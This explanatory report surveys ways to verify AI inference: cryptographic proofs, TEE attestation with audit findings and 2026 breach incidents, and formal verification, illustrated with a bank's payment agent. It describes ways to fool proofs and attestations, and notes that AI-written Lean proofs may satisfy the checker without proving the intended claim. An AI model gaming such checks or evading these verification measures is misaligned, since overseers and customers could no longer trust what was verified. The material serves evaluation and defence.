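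As with Anna's matrix, the order of the steps matters. In the insurance workflow, the provider sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so it could train one to do well on those cases. It couldn't do this if it had to commit before the evaluator chose the questions.

The evaluator also has to test the same system that the commitment covers. A good result for the original floating-point model is only indirect evidence about the integer model that customers will use. Results obtained with a different system prompt or sampling settings are also indirect evidence, because these can change a model's behaviour even when the weights stay the same. Song's published identifier covers the weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule together. If the evaluator reports such an identifier with the results, the vendor has less room to change the system afterwards.

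## What current inference proofs establish, and what they cost

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took about 13 minutes to prove 2,048 tokens of inference by a model with 13 billion weights, according to Solberg. A year later, zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, a model about a hundred times smaller, in 22 seconds on a 16-core processor. Two systems from 2026, FlashProve and Solberg's Sable, handle much larger computations. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Both systems still take far longer to prove a computation than a server takes to run it, and they check different parts of a reply.

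### How much of a reply a proof covers

Anthropic's team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks and uses about 17 billion weights per token. The prover's work for each request depends on those 17 billion weights, which is one reason it can handle a model this large.

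By default, each FlashProve proof checks a single token, showing which token the committed model ranks highest as the next one after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. Solberg describes an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply, but the test is looser than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. FlashProve does not check random sampling. It also can't detect that a provider cut a reply short, because the shortened text passes as a complete reply.

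One checked token would be of little use to the bank, because a payment draft might have 200 tokens, a dozen of them in the account number. The bank would need the optional setting, and would have to find out how loose that setting's test is and confirm for itself that each draft is complete. The length limit is also a problem, because the system prompt, invoice and draft together would have to fit into about 700 words.

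A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including every generated token, the sampling from an agreed seed and the rule for where the reply stops. Solberg has proved texts of up to 16,384 tokens. But Sable's proofs gradually reveal the weights, so it suits only open models. If the bank's vendor keeps its weights secret, neither system offers both that secrecy and a check of the whole reply. DeepProve, another 2026 system, also aims to prove every token a model generates for a prompt.

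### Time, size and price

The FlashProve timings below come from its own performance guide, which Razzaq quotes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026). Solberg measured Sable on three models. The table covers two of them, Qwen2.5-32B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. On the third, Qwen3-32B, Sable took 122 seconds for 4,096 tokens.

| | FlashProve | Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
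|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | 32.5 billion | 30.5 billion, 3.3 billion used per token |
| Text length | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Hardware | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Proving time | 221 to 226 seconds for 24 texts | 92.5 seconds | 84.7 seconds |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB per text | 141 MB | 111 MB |
| Checking time | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one core | 20 seconds on one core |
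| Overhead | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of vLLM | 50 times Sable's own server, about 90 times SGLang | 17 times Sable's own server |
| Weights hidden | Yes | No | No |
| Tokens checked | One by default, optionally all by a looser test | All, with sampling and the stopping rule | All, with sampling and the stopping rule |

FlashProve's advertised speed of about 110 tokens per second counts the tokens the model reads. In the default setting, checking 24 next tokens takes 24 proofs and about 220 seconds, or roughly nine seconds of GPU time per token. Proving one text at a time, instead of many together, lowers the advertised speed to 17 tokens per second, and a full-length proof then takes about a minute.

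Before it can prove anything, the provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Maverick's compressed weights take up 232 GB, nearly three times what the H100 can hold, so the prover keeps them in the computer's main memory and sends them to the GPU a piece at a time. Each commitment is limited to 688,127 batches, which allows about 16 million requests in batches of 24. A provider that proved every request separately would reach the limit after 688,127 requests and have to publish a new commitment. The bank would then need evidence that the new commitment refers to the model it approved.

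For long texts, Sable's proving time grows faster than the text's length, because attention relates every token to all the earlier ones. Solberg needed 398 seconds for one text of 16,384 tokens but only 253 seconds for four texts of 4,096 tokens in a single proof. With the GPU rented at $2.50 an hour, he estimates the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token proof and 28 cents for a 16,384-token one. If the bank wanted proofs only for drafts above €10,000, it would hardly notice the expense, and could probably wait a minute and a half for each one.

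Checking is slow for a different reason in each system. FlashProve's verifier barely benefits from extra processors. Most of Sable's checking time goes into unoptimised Python code, and Solberg estimates that a fully compiled verifier would need a few seconds. Sable's proofs are also too large to send with every reply. Solberg plans to replace each one with a much smaller proof that the verifier accepted it, but has built only some of the parts.

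### Why the overheads can't be ranked

Sable's overhead of 50 and FlashProve's 72 to 94 are not directly comparable because they use different baselines. FlashProve's baseline is vLLM running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s, as Pogorelec explains in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Song adds that the comparison is with prefill, when a server reads the prompt. Prefill is fast because the server can process all of the prompt's tokens at once. For Sable, Solberg divides the proving time by the time his own integer server takes to read a prompt and write 16 tokens. When he compares the same proof with SGLang running an 8-bit floating-point version of the model, the overhead is about 90.

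A proof's overhead looks smaller when it is measured against a slow baseline. Sable's overhead for Qwen3-30B-A3B is only 17×, largely because Solberg's server generates tokens five times more slowly with that model than with the similar-sized Qwen3-32B. The same proof takes 41 times as long as processing the prompt alone.

The overhead also depends on the length of the reply and the server's load. For a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply, Sable would need about 104 seconds to produce a proof at the speed Solberg measured for a 4,096-token text. His server takes about 20 seconds to answer such a request when it has no others, so the overhead would be about 5. When the server handles 32 requests at once, it takes the equivalent of 2.4 seconds for each, so the overhead would be about 43 for the same proof.

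Solberg also divides proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights each token uses, which removes the server from the comparison. By this measure, FlashProve needs 0.56 trillionths of a second per weight per token. Sable needs 0.48 to 0.75 for Qwen2.5-32B and 3.4 to 6.3 for the mixture of experts. This comparison is fairer, but the systems ran on different GPUs, and FlashProve's figure includes hiding the weights while Sable's includes longer texts. The bank would learn more by asking a vendor how long it takes, and how much it costs, to prove one of the bank's own invoices.

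### The accuracy of the integer model

FlashProve and Sable both prove inference for an integer model, so customers have to use that model instead of the floating-point original. Solberg measured how much three of his integer models differ from the ordinary 16-bit versions on WikiText-2 (a collection of Wikipedia articles), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and GSM8K (a set of school maths problems).

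The table includes perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of real text. A model with a perplexity of 5 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Model | Rise in perplexity | Same top token | MMLU, 16-bit and integer | GSM8K, 16-bit and integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3% | 86.3% | 83.2% and 81.8% | 88.6% and 88.0% |
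| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% | 82.4% | 81.8% and 80.4% | 93.9% and 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.9% | 88.7% | 79.6% and 78.0% | 92.7% and 91.4% |

An ordinary 8-bit floating-point copy of Qwen2.5-32B stays much closer to the original than the integer model does. Its perplexity is 0.7% higher than the original's, and its top token matches the original's at 95.5% of positions. A customer who would object to being served an 8-bit copy without being told therefore has more reason to ask about the integer model.

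The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different top token from the original at 13.7% of positions, but its top choice was the actual next token almost as often, 60.4% of the time compared with 62.0%. Most disagreements therefore replaced one guess with another that was about as good. Full replies will still diverge quickly. If every token had an independent 13.7% chance of changing, only about 5% of 20-token passages would be identical. A payment draft is more predictable than an encyclopedia article, so the bank should measure agreement on its own drafts.

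Solberg reports that the top token from FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of WikiText-2 passages and 9.4% in another. These figures look better than Sable's, but they are for a different model, and FlashProve was not benchmarked on whole tasks. It also started from a 4-bit release of Maverick's weights, which may account for some of the difference.

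Average scores can hide a change in behaviour. On the maths problems, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a rambling step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the 16-bit version. The integer model got 89.2% of those 527 answers right and 94.2% of its direct answers right. Solberg attributes most of the integer model's lower score to the change of style. An evaluator who had tested only the 16-bit version would not have known about this change. They could also miss a change that matters for safety, such as in how often a model refuses requests.

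Greater precision would recover some of the loss but slow down proving. In Qwen2.5-32B, about a third of the gap in perplexity comes from rounding the numbers that attention compares when weighting earlier tokens. Storing these in 12 bits instead of 8 would make proving take an estimated 1.3 times as long for 4,096 tokens and 1.7 times as long for 16,384. In Qwen3-32B, most of the loss arises at a different step, so a fix that works for one model may do little for another.

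A provider that wants to be able to prove any reply has to serve the integer model all the time, so its throughput is lower even when nobody asks for a proof. With 32 requests at once, Solberg's server produced 213 tokens per second, while SGLang produced 366 with the 8-bit floating-point version. Part of the difference comes from the server's engineering, because it reads prompts only two at a time.

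Finally, an integer model has no defined output if an intermediate number leaves its permitted range, so an honest prover cannot produce a proof in that case. Solberg looked for such cases in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and in 160 texts designed to produce them, such as one token repeated 4,096 times, and found none. Someone who knows the weights could search more effectively. If the model is open, a customer who is refused a proof can at least run the integer model to check whether a number really left its range.

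### Checking a sample of the native computation

Song's FlashProve-Next checks random pieces of the server's normal floating-point computation, within the rounding error allowed for each operation, and so avoids the integer model. When the reply is complete, the provider commits to its record of the computation, and a hash of that record selects the pieces to check.

The number of pieces sampled depends on how much bad computation the bank will tolerate. At the default threshold of one half, the proof draws 105 samples from each of three groups. If half of a group is bad, the chance that all 105 samples miss the bad half is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A cheat can keep altering the record until the hash selects only good pieces, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which raises the chance of success to about 2⁻⁴¹. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 691 samples per group and about 6.6 times as much work to produce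 the proof.

The default threshold is strict enough to catch the common ways of saving money. If a provider sends a request to a cheaper model, every piece counts as bad. When Song reduced the precision of all the matrix multiplications, 68% of that computation counted as bad by direct comparison, and 100% under the system's accounting rule, which also traces errors through neighbouring steps. But a provider can still pass every time by keeping the bad share just under one half.

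Some cheats save more computation than the threshold suggests, because the system doesn't count all skipped work as bad. For example, a provider could ignore earlier tokens that have very little influence on the next one. The effect on the result is no larger than a rounding error, so the proof has to allow it. Song estimated this saving on Qwen3-4B, using software that was given in advance which tokens it could ignore. When the check covered only attention's outputs, the provider could skip 12–15% of the computation for texts of about 4,000 tokens and 34–55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more number from the attention step reduced these savings to 6–8% and 19–37%, respectively.

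Another attack replaces the model's internal record of the earlier text with zeros after the first few layers. The later steps then agree with each other because they all work on zeros. In a model with 80 layers, Song estimates that doing this after the sixth could save about 70% of the work of reading the prompt, while only about 4% of the computation would count as bad. He has not measured how much it would damage the replies. He leaves this attack outside the guarantee because its only purpose is to fool the proof, but a bank still has to consider it if it wants protection from determined cheats as well as those just trying to save money.

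Honest providers must also be able to pass. Song found no false rejections in 1.85 million pieces of matrix multiplication and 1.96 million rows of other operations from five models. His target is at most about one failed reply in a million. If the matrix multiplication pieces were a random sample, zero failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.6 per million pieces. At 315 samples per proof, that could mean one failed reply in 2,000. Support for meeting the target therefore comes mainly from Song's argument that an honest result always passes if the provider's kernels stay within their stated rounding limits.

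The prototype does not yet show that this approach takes little compute when the weights are secret. It used 450 seconds of GPU time for Qwen3-0.6B, a model more than 50 times smaller than Qwen2.5-32B, even in a weaker setting with 153 samples and an externally supplied random seed. Checking an 8 MB proof takes about 10 milliseconds. Song also proved part of the computation of Qwen3-30B-A3B in 1.5 seconds, but the verifier could see the weights involved.

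In a still lighter approach, the provider commits to the values inside the network and reveals only a few of them, along random paths from the output back to the input. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the proofs are moderately larger. One check can easily miss cheating, so this approach suits a provider that answers many requests and faces a penalty if caught. Like other spot checks, it would protect poorly against a single forged payment draft.

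### Does the program match the proof?

The program the bank runs can contain errors that the protocol's security proof does not cover. Cryptographers have repeatedly found serious errors in implementations of proof systems whose underlying mathematics was sound. Typically the programmers had left out an equation or a limit, or the Fiat–Shamir hash did not cover the whole statement. Correctly generated proofs still pass in both cases, so users may notice nothing until somebody forges a proof.

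FlashProve's protocol has Lean proofs of completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. But the system exists as a paper, a Lean version of the protocol, and the code that runs, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that all three agree. Somebody has to compare them by hand, and the release includes a visual tool to help.

The release also contains two verifiers. The slow one is written in Lean, and its designers have proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The fast one, written in C++, is for everyday use and has no such proof. The two agreed on every test proof, which is reassuring, but an attacker would look for an untested proof that only the C++ verifier accepts. The bank could use the fast verifier for routine drafts, keep the proofs, and run the slow verifier on the proof for any disputed payment.

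Anthropic's team has not formally verified the prover. An error in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, so customers don't need to trust the prover for soundness. The provider does need to trust it to keep the weights hidden. If the prover generated its random numbers badly, for instance, its proofs could reveal weights even though the protocol's zero-knowledge theorem is true.

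The Lean proofs also need some scrutiny. 杨 reports that they make up about 95% of the code repository, nearly 400 MB, and that Anthropic's model Claude did much of the writing, programming, testing and review. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, explains that a check in Lean is valuable evidence, but that AI-generated Lean code needs some tests first. An AI may find a way to satisfy the checker without proving what people wanted, and Lean itself has had a soundness bug.

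Lean checks the 400 MB of proof steps, but a person still has to read the theorems and the definitions they use. A theorem can be correct and still describe an integer model whose tables differ from those in the program. An evaluator should therefore ask who outside the company has compared the model with the program, and for which version of the code.

Sable has no machine-checked proof, and Solberg lists one as future work. He relies on written arguments and attempts to break the system. On a small two-layer test model, he corrupted each message of a proof in turn, substituted other weights, chose tokens that didn't follow from the seed, and forged values that exploit wraparound arithmetic. The verifier rejected all of these. Such tests are much better evidence than showing that the verifier accepts honest proofs, but they cover only the attacks Solberg thought of.

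FlashProve-Next falls between the other two. Its Lean files contain 696 definitions and theorems with no missing steps, and the verifier caught cheating in all 14 of Song's test cases. But the proofs cover only parts of the system, and the claim that honest servers stay within the rounding limits depends on GPU software that nobody has verified in Lean. For any of the three, a vendor that calls a reply "cryptographically proved" should be able to name the program that checks it, the theorem that applies to that program, and the steps between them that rest on testing alone.

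## Hardware attestation and what audits of it have found

Hardware attestation works with an unmodified inference server, so it avoids the integer model and long proving times of cryptographic proofs. The provider runs the server in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine closed to its operator, and the chip signs a report, called an attestation, on the code loaded there. The bank could check this report before sending the agent an invoice, but it would have to rely on the chip maker and on every program inside the TEE.

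### From the chip to the customer

The current TEEs for servers, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so providers can run existing software inside it. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory to keep the operator from reading it, and some recent GPUs have a confidential mode that extends this protection to the model's arithmetic.

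For the bank's payment agent, attestation would work like this:

1. The vendor publishes the server software and the hash that a chip should calculate for it.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the code and settings it loads. The resulting value is the measurement.
3. The bank's computer sends a fresh random number. The processor puts this number, the measurement and the server's public encryption key into a report, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
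4. The bank's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the measurement against the published hash, and the random number against the one it sent.
5. If everything matches, it encrypts the invoice so that only the software in the TEE can decrypt it.

If the vendor changed one character of the server's code, the measurement would change and the bank's computer would not send the invoice. The random number prevents anyone from presenting an old report as new. Without the encryption key, the bank could check a genuine TEE and then send the invoice somewhere else.

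According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), passing these checks shows that the machine started with the approved software in a genuine TEE. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) stresses that attestation guarantees nothing about what a device computes afterwards. To conclude that the approved model wrote a draft, the bank also has to know that the approved software sends out only that model's output, and somebody has to examine the software to establish this.

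Including the weights and the GPU in attestation requires more checks. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which the measured software contains hashes of the weights, which the provider downloads separately. A loader compares the downloaded files with these hashes, and another program checks the GPU's attestation and confirms that its confidential mode is on. The serving program, vLLM, starts only if these checks succeed. Customers don't examine the GPU's evidence, so they rely on the attested software to check it properly.

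### What the bank has to rely on

The trusted computing base is longer than for a cryptographic proof:

- Chip makers: their keys, firmware and chips.
- Physical machine: nobody has tampered with the server's memory or circuit boards.
- Software in the TEE: the operating system, the program that decrypts requests, the serving program and all their libraries.
- Unmeasured inputs: any file or setting the server reads that the measurement doesn't cover.
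- Published hash: it really comes from source code that somebody has inspected.
- Checking program: it makes every comparison and stops if one fails.

NEAR AI (2026), a company that sells TEE-based inference, says that in most deployments the company running the machines also checks the attestation. The customer must then trust the operator's word. To address this, NEAR AI added Intel's Trust Authority service as an independent check, though a customer whose server has an Intel processor then relies on Intel for both the processor and the check.

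Availability is also limited. Song points out that this kind of attestation depends on particular confidential-computing GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Ansari found in September 2026 that Google and Amazon rented out TEEs but did not offer attested inference through their ready-made model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock. Anthropic and OpenAI did not document such a service either. This may change soon. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sketches a design that protects both the customer's data and the model, and OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, according to Miller (2026) in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*.

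Hardware attestation slows a model much less than cryptographic proofs do. *πCreds* (2026) explains that most of the delay comes from moving data between the processor and the GPU, not from the computation, so many language models run almost as fast as usual. NEAR AI puts the added delay at about 5–10%, or one to two seconds on a reply that normally takes 20 seconds. That is a seller's figure, so the bank should time its own invoices with the confidential mode on and off.

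### What attestation can be used to claim

Hardware attestation applies most directly to the bank's identity claim. A valid report supports that claim for every reply from the server if the measured software fixes the weights, system prompt and sampling settings, and can send only what the model produces with them. But the vendor can leave any of these out of the measurement, and the report will look just as valid.

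A similar report can support a claim about a safety test. Readers of a benchmark score normally can't confirm which model produced it, and the model's owner and the tester may each have material they want to keep secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. The provider and the auditor load the model, the audit code and the test data into a TEE, which runs the benchmark and publishes an attested result. The provider doesn't see the questions, so it can't train on them, and the auditor doesn't get the weights. If a customer's own attestation later identifies the same weights, the customer knows that the score belongs to the model in use.

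The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which protect computation on the CPU but not on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues chose this basic technology to show that the design doesn't need special features, and they expect other TEEs to have lower overhead and a smaller trusted computing base. They note that Nvidia's H100 would allow larger models, but that its confidential mode didn't support using multiple GPUs together, which the largest models need. An attested score also has all the weaknesses of the benchmark used to produce it.

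The same approach could give auditors access to a model's internal activations without letting them take a copy of its weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, say that laboratories heavily restrict such access.

A vendor may also want to keep its software secret. The bank can then compare the measurement with a published hash but can't find out what the code does. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes solving this with two TEE workloads. One compiles the secret source code and certifies which program resulted. The other runs automated checks on the same source code and certifies the results. Together, the certificates show that the running program came from code that passed the checks. In the prototype, which uses Intel's older SGX technology, the check is Bandit, a scanner for security mistakes in Python code. A clean result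 would be useful to the bank, but a scanner can't find every flaw.

A proof of guardrail applies attestation to individual replies. A guardrail is a program, often another language model, that inspects an agent's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The developer runs a publicly available guardrail in a TEE, along with software that sends every reply through it, and attaches an attestation to each reply. Users can then check that the named guardrail processed the reply they received, even if the developer keeps the rest of the agent secret.

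This exposes a vendor that advertises a guardrail but leaves it switched off. It doesn't make the reply safe, because the guardrail may fail to recognise a harmful reply, and a dishonest developer can experiment with a public guardrail until the agent's harmful replies get past it. A guardrail can also work as designed but screen for the wrong thing. For example, one that screens for abusive language would correctly pass a polite payment draft with a fraudster's account number. The bank would need separate measurements of how often the guardrail misses the errors that matter to the bank.

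### Data outside the measurement

WhatsApp offers AI features such as message summaries, although it encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. A model has to read the messages to summarise them, so Meta runs it in TEEs with AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four:

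- The server loaded configuration files after the hardware had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to add harmful code without changing the measurement.
- The measurement left out tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. False tables could have given an attacker access to protected memory.
- The client checked whether AMD's firmware was up to date, but accepted the version number that the firmware itself reported. Compromised firmware could have reported a false number. AMD's signed certificate contains a reliable one.
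- The attestation contained no random number or timestamp from the client. Someone who broke into one TEE once could have kept using its report to impersonate a genuine server.

In all four cases, an attacker could have defeated the protection while the client still saw a valid attestation. Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, in which testers supply bad inputs or make components misbehave, and says it would have caught many of the issues. The bank can ask for the results of such tests and for a list of everything the server reads at startup, showing which items the measurement covers.

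Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 issues and partly addressed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and explained why. Trail of Bits concludes that TEEs can support private AI features. It attributes the problems to implementation and deployment rather than to the idea of a TEE, but expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

### The right software on the wrong machine

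An attestation identifies the software on a machine but not the machine's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on how clients combine attestation with TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections. A client could check a legitimate server and then encrypt its data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

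The weakness affected both Meta's system for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems. Meta had put a random number from each connection into the attestation. That stops an attacker from reusing an old report, but a connection can be diverted even when the report is new. So when a vendor says that its encrypted channel is tied to the attestation, the bank should ask how, and whether anyone has tested the method against diversion.

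Rezabek (2026) studies how to tie an attested machine to a known cloud provider. The customer then relies on that provider to protect the hardware and issue correct certificates, but not to keep the data confidential. Some of the pieces already exist, such as the certificates Google signs for a security component in its cloud machines.

Location also matters because people with physical access can attack the hardware. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke TEEs with a device on the connection between the processor and its memory. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), a later attack combined such a device with control of the server to make the processor accept outdated encrypted data. It worked on both Intel's and AMD's technology.

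A remote attacker can't easily attach hardware to a server, but the operator can, and a TEE is meant to keep the operator out. If the bank's vendor owns the machines, attestation is therefore weak evidence that a determined vendor isn't cheating. A vendor that rents them from a large cloud company would need help from that company's staff. Trail of Bits raised the same concern about AMD's technology, and Meta had to add controls on which processors its system would accept.

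### A valid report for the wrong computation

Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, summarises his group's audit *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, which examined six TEE-based inference systems and identified nine recurring classes of failure. In the three that Kang describes, the checks passed even though:

- the model was not the one the user had approved
- nobody had checked the generation settings
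- no evidence showed that the processor and the GPU had taken part in the same inference

The last and least obvious failure is that a processor's report and a GPU's report can both be genuine but come from different jobs. The bank would then have two valid signatures but no evidence that the attested GPU had produced the payment draft.

These failures are directly relevant to the bank's identity claim. To test the claim, an evaluator could have the vendor change the weights, system prompt and settings one at a time and see whether the bank's checking program rejects the server each time. If the program accepts a server with a different system prompt, the attestation doesn't support that part of the claim.

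Kang also points out that approved software could return the correct reply while writing the prompt to a log outside the TEE. A check of the model's identity would not reveal this, because the model did what the customer expected.

### The incidents of November 2026

Many providers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store customers' prompts. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos tested such promises by sending about two million prompts containing unique web links and fake credentials. Anyone who used one of these must have read the prompt. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three providers for months without the providers' knowledge. The stolen data included prompts marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which passes requests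 to other providers, dropped all three.

Miller says they appear to be AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala sells only TEE-based inference, but by Miller's account its breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection, and the attack also involved a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. The hardware worked as designed, but Phala hadn't deployed it properly.

Months earlier, in May, *Is private inference real yet?* reported a similar weakness in all of Phala's own models, which ran on development versions of the system software that let the operator log in. The attestation disclosed the setting that allowed this, because it was part of the measured configuration, so customers could have noticed it and refused to connect. A program that checks only whether the attestation is valid would have accepted it.

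Phala had another incident in June. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) says a flaw in its management interface let an attacker change some customers' virtual machines and possibly read secrets stored in their settings. An evaluator therefore also has to examine the systems that start, stop and update a TEE.

In the NEAR AI incident, a flaw in SGLang, the serving program inside the TEE, let an attacker run code on an inference server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on November 8 the attacker could have observed requests on that server, including confidential ones. The attacker also obtained account details for about 100 users and data from 18 agents that were not running in a TEE. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from vulnerabilities in the software inside the TEE. It fixed the flaw on all its servers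 and reported it to SGLang's developers.

The attestation identified the approved software and could have been completely accurate, but that software was vulnerable. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software releases since July. In August its reviewers noticed that some control functions required no password, but Miller reports that they missed the two flaws the attacker combined.

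### The flaw that four reviews missed

Venice resells private inference and encrypts prompts on the way to a TEE at another company. In November, a security researcher who publishes as KTibow reported a flaw in how replies were protected. The key for encrypting the reply was sent outside the encrypted part of the request, where Venice's server could replace it. An insider at Venice, or someone who broke into that server, could therefore have substituted another key and read the replies.

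Miller reports that four volunteer reviews of the same code since March missed this. One was his own, and two were by Juraj Bednar, who built a program that encrypts prompts for Venice on the user's computer. Bednar did find other weaknesses. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) says that the gateway, the first protected machine to receive a prompt, ran a development version of its system software. The gateway also built its program each time it started, using stored files from earlier builds, so the measurement didn't identify the exact code that ran.

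Reading public code is worthwhile, but even reviewers who know the system well can miss a flaw. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this group of systems, a 2025 review of dstack, the open-source framework that NEAR AI and Phala both use. He also knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty programme, which would pay outsiders to report flaws. If a vendor says that its code is open and that several people have checked it, the bank should ask who they were, which version they read and which parts they left out.

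### Reproducible builds and public logs

Several of these gaps have known remedies. One is a reproducible build, which lets anybody compile the published source code and get exactly the same program, and therefore the same measurement. Without one, a matching measurement shows that the server is running the program the provider named, but not that it was built from the code reviewers read. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress towards reproducible builds but that full reproducibility remains difficult.

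A public log records every release, so a provider can't quietly give one customer a special version. The commentary site Unmitigated Risk describes how Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests from its devices. Apple publishes each production build in the log, and a device connects only to servers whose measurements appear there. Researchers can also run a virtual copy of the system to test Apple's claims.

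A log would help the bank most after something had gone wrong. If the log kept the attestation for each payment draft, an investigator could look up which software was running on the day of a disputed payment. If the investigator found a previously unknown flaw in that software, they could also identify which drafts the affected version had produced.

Logs can also slow down unreviewed changes. NEAR AI records changes to its configuration on a public blockchain, and *Is private inference real yet?* describes a client that refuses any new configuration until a reviewer has approved it. Partly for this reason, the May assessment rated NEAR AI above Phala. The log didn't prevent a breach at NEAR AI in November, because a log shows outsiders which software ran but can't show that the software has no flaws.

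### Proofs about the software inside

Kang's group proposes two designs, in a project called Confine, for proving mathematically that the software in a TEE handles private data correctly. The attestation identifies the program, and a proof establishes what that program can do. A customer's computer checks the attestation against an approved list before sending anything.

Verity, an inference service that the group built so that it could be verified, runs the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The proofs establish that a successful reply depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the encrypted channel of the client who sent the request. They also cover the reuse of private memory, where a badly written server might leave behind intermediate results that the model stored while generating text. If Alice asks about her medical record and Bob sends the next request,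 leftover data could affect Bob's reply even if the program reads only memory it is allowed to read. The proofs rule this out under their stated assumptions.

Bastion, which the group developed with the company Intrinsic Technologies, uses an existing small inference engine, llama2.c, without changing it. The proof shows that the compiled version can't create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private channel. It holds for any weights that fit the layout of Llama-2-7B, so a provider can replace them with others that fit without a new proof. Unlike Verity's proof, it doesn't establish that the model's calculations are correct.

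These proofs address the risk that an approved program secretly logs prompts, but they don't prevent tampering with the server's memory. They also cover much simpler software than SGLang, so the bank can't assume that a vendor's production server has similar guarantees.

However, proofs about larger programs are becoming feasible. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026), AI agents proved security properties of the unmodified machine code of libsignal, which implements the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, all of which Lean checked. The result still depends on about 26,000 lines that define the required properties and the processor's behaviour.

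## Proving properties of a neural network for all inputs

Formal verification can prove limits on a neural network's outputs. Unlike a cryptographic proof of inference, it covers every input in a stated set, including those that nobody has tried. Attestation can identify the network on a server, and proofs like those of Kang's group can show that the program around it doesn't leak prompts, but neither limits what the network outputs. Verification tools can prove such limits for many small networks with numerical inputs. For language models, researchers have proved only narrow statements, mostly about small or simplified models.

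### The statement to prove

Write *f* for the network. The statement is

for all *x* in *X*: *f*(*x*) is in *Y*

where *X* is the set of inputs and *Y* the set of acceptable outputs. A verification tool tries to prove this or to find a counterexample, which is an input in *X* whose output is not in *Y*. If it can do neither in the time available, it returns "unknown".

Much of the research concerns local robustness. Suppose a classifier labels a photo *x*₀ as a stop sign. *X* then contains every image whose pixel values all lie within a small distance ε of the photo's:

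*X* = {*x* : |*xᵢ* − *x*₀*ᵢ*| ≤ ε for every *i*}

*Y* contains the outputs in which "stop sign" has the highest score. With ε = 1/255, the proof establishes that the label stays the same however the pixels change, as long as none changes by more than one brightness level. Each new photo requires a separate proof, and the proof doesn't cover a sticker on the sign, which would change some pixels by far more than ε.

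Another standard case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and calculates a score for each of five possible pieces of advice, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Here *X* is a range of distances, angles and speeds that a pilot would recognise as dangerous, so it is easier to judge how useful the proof is.

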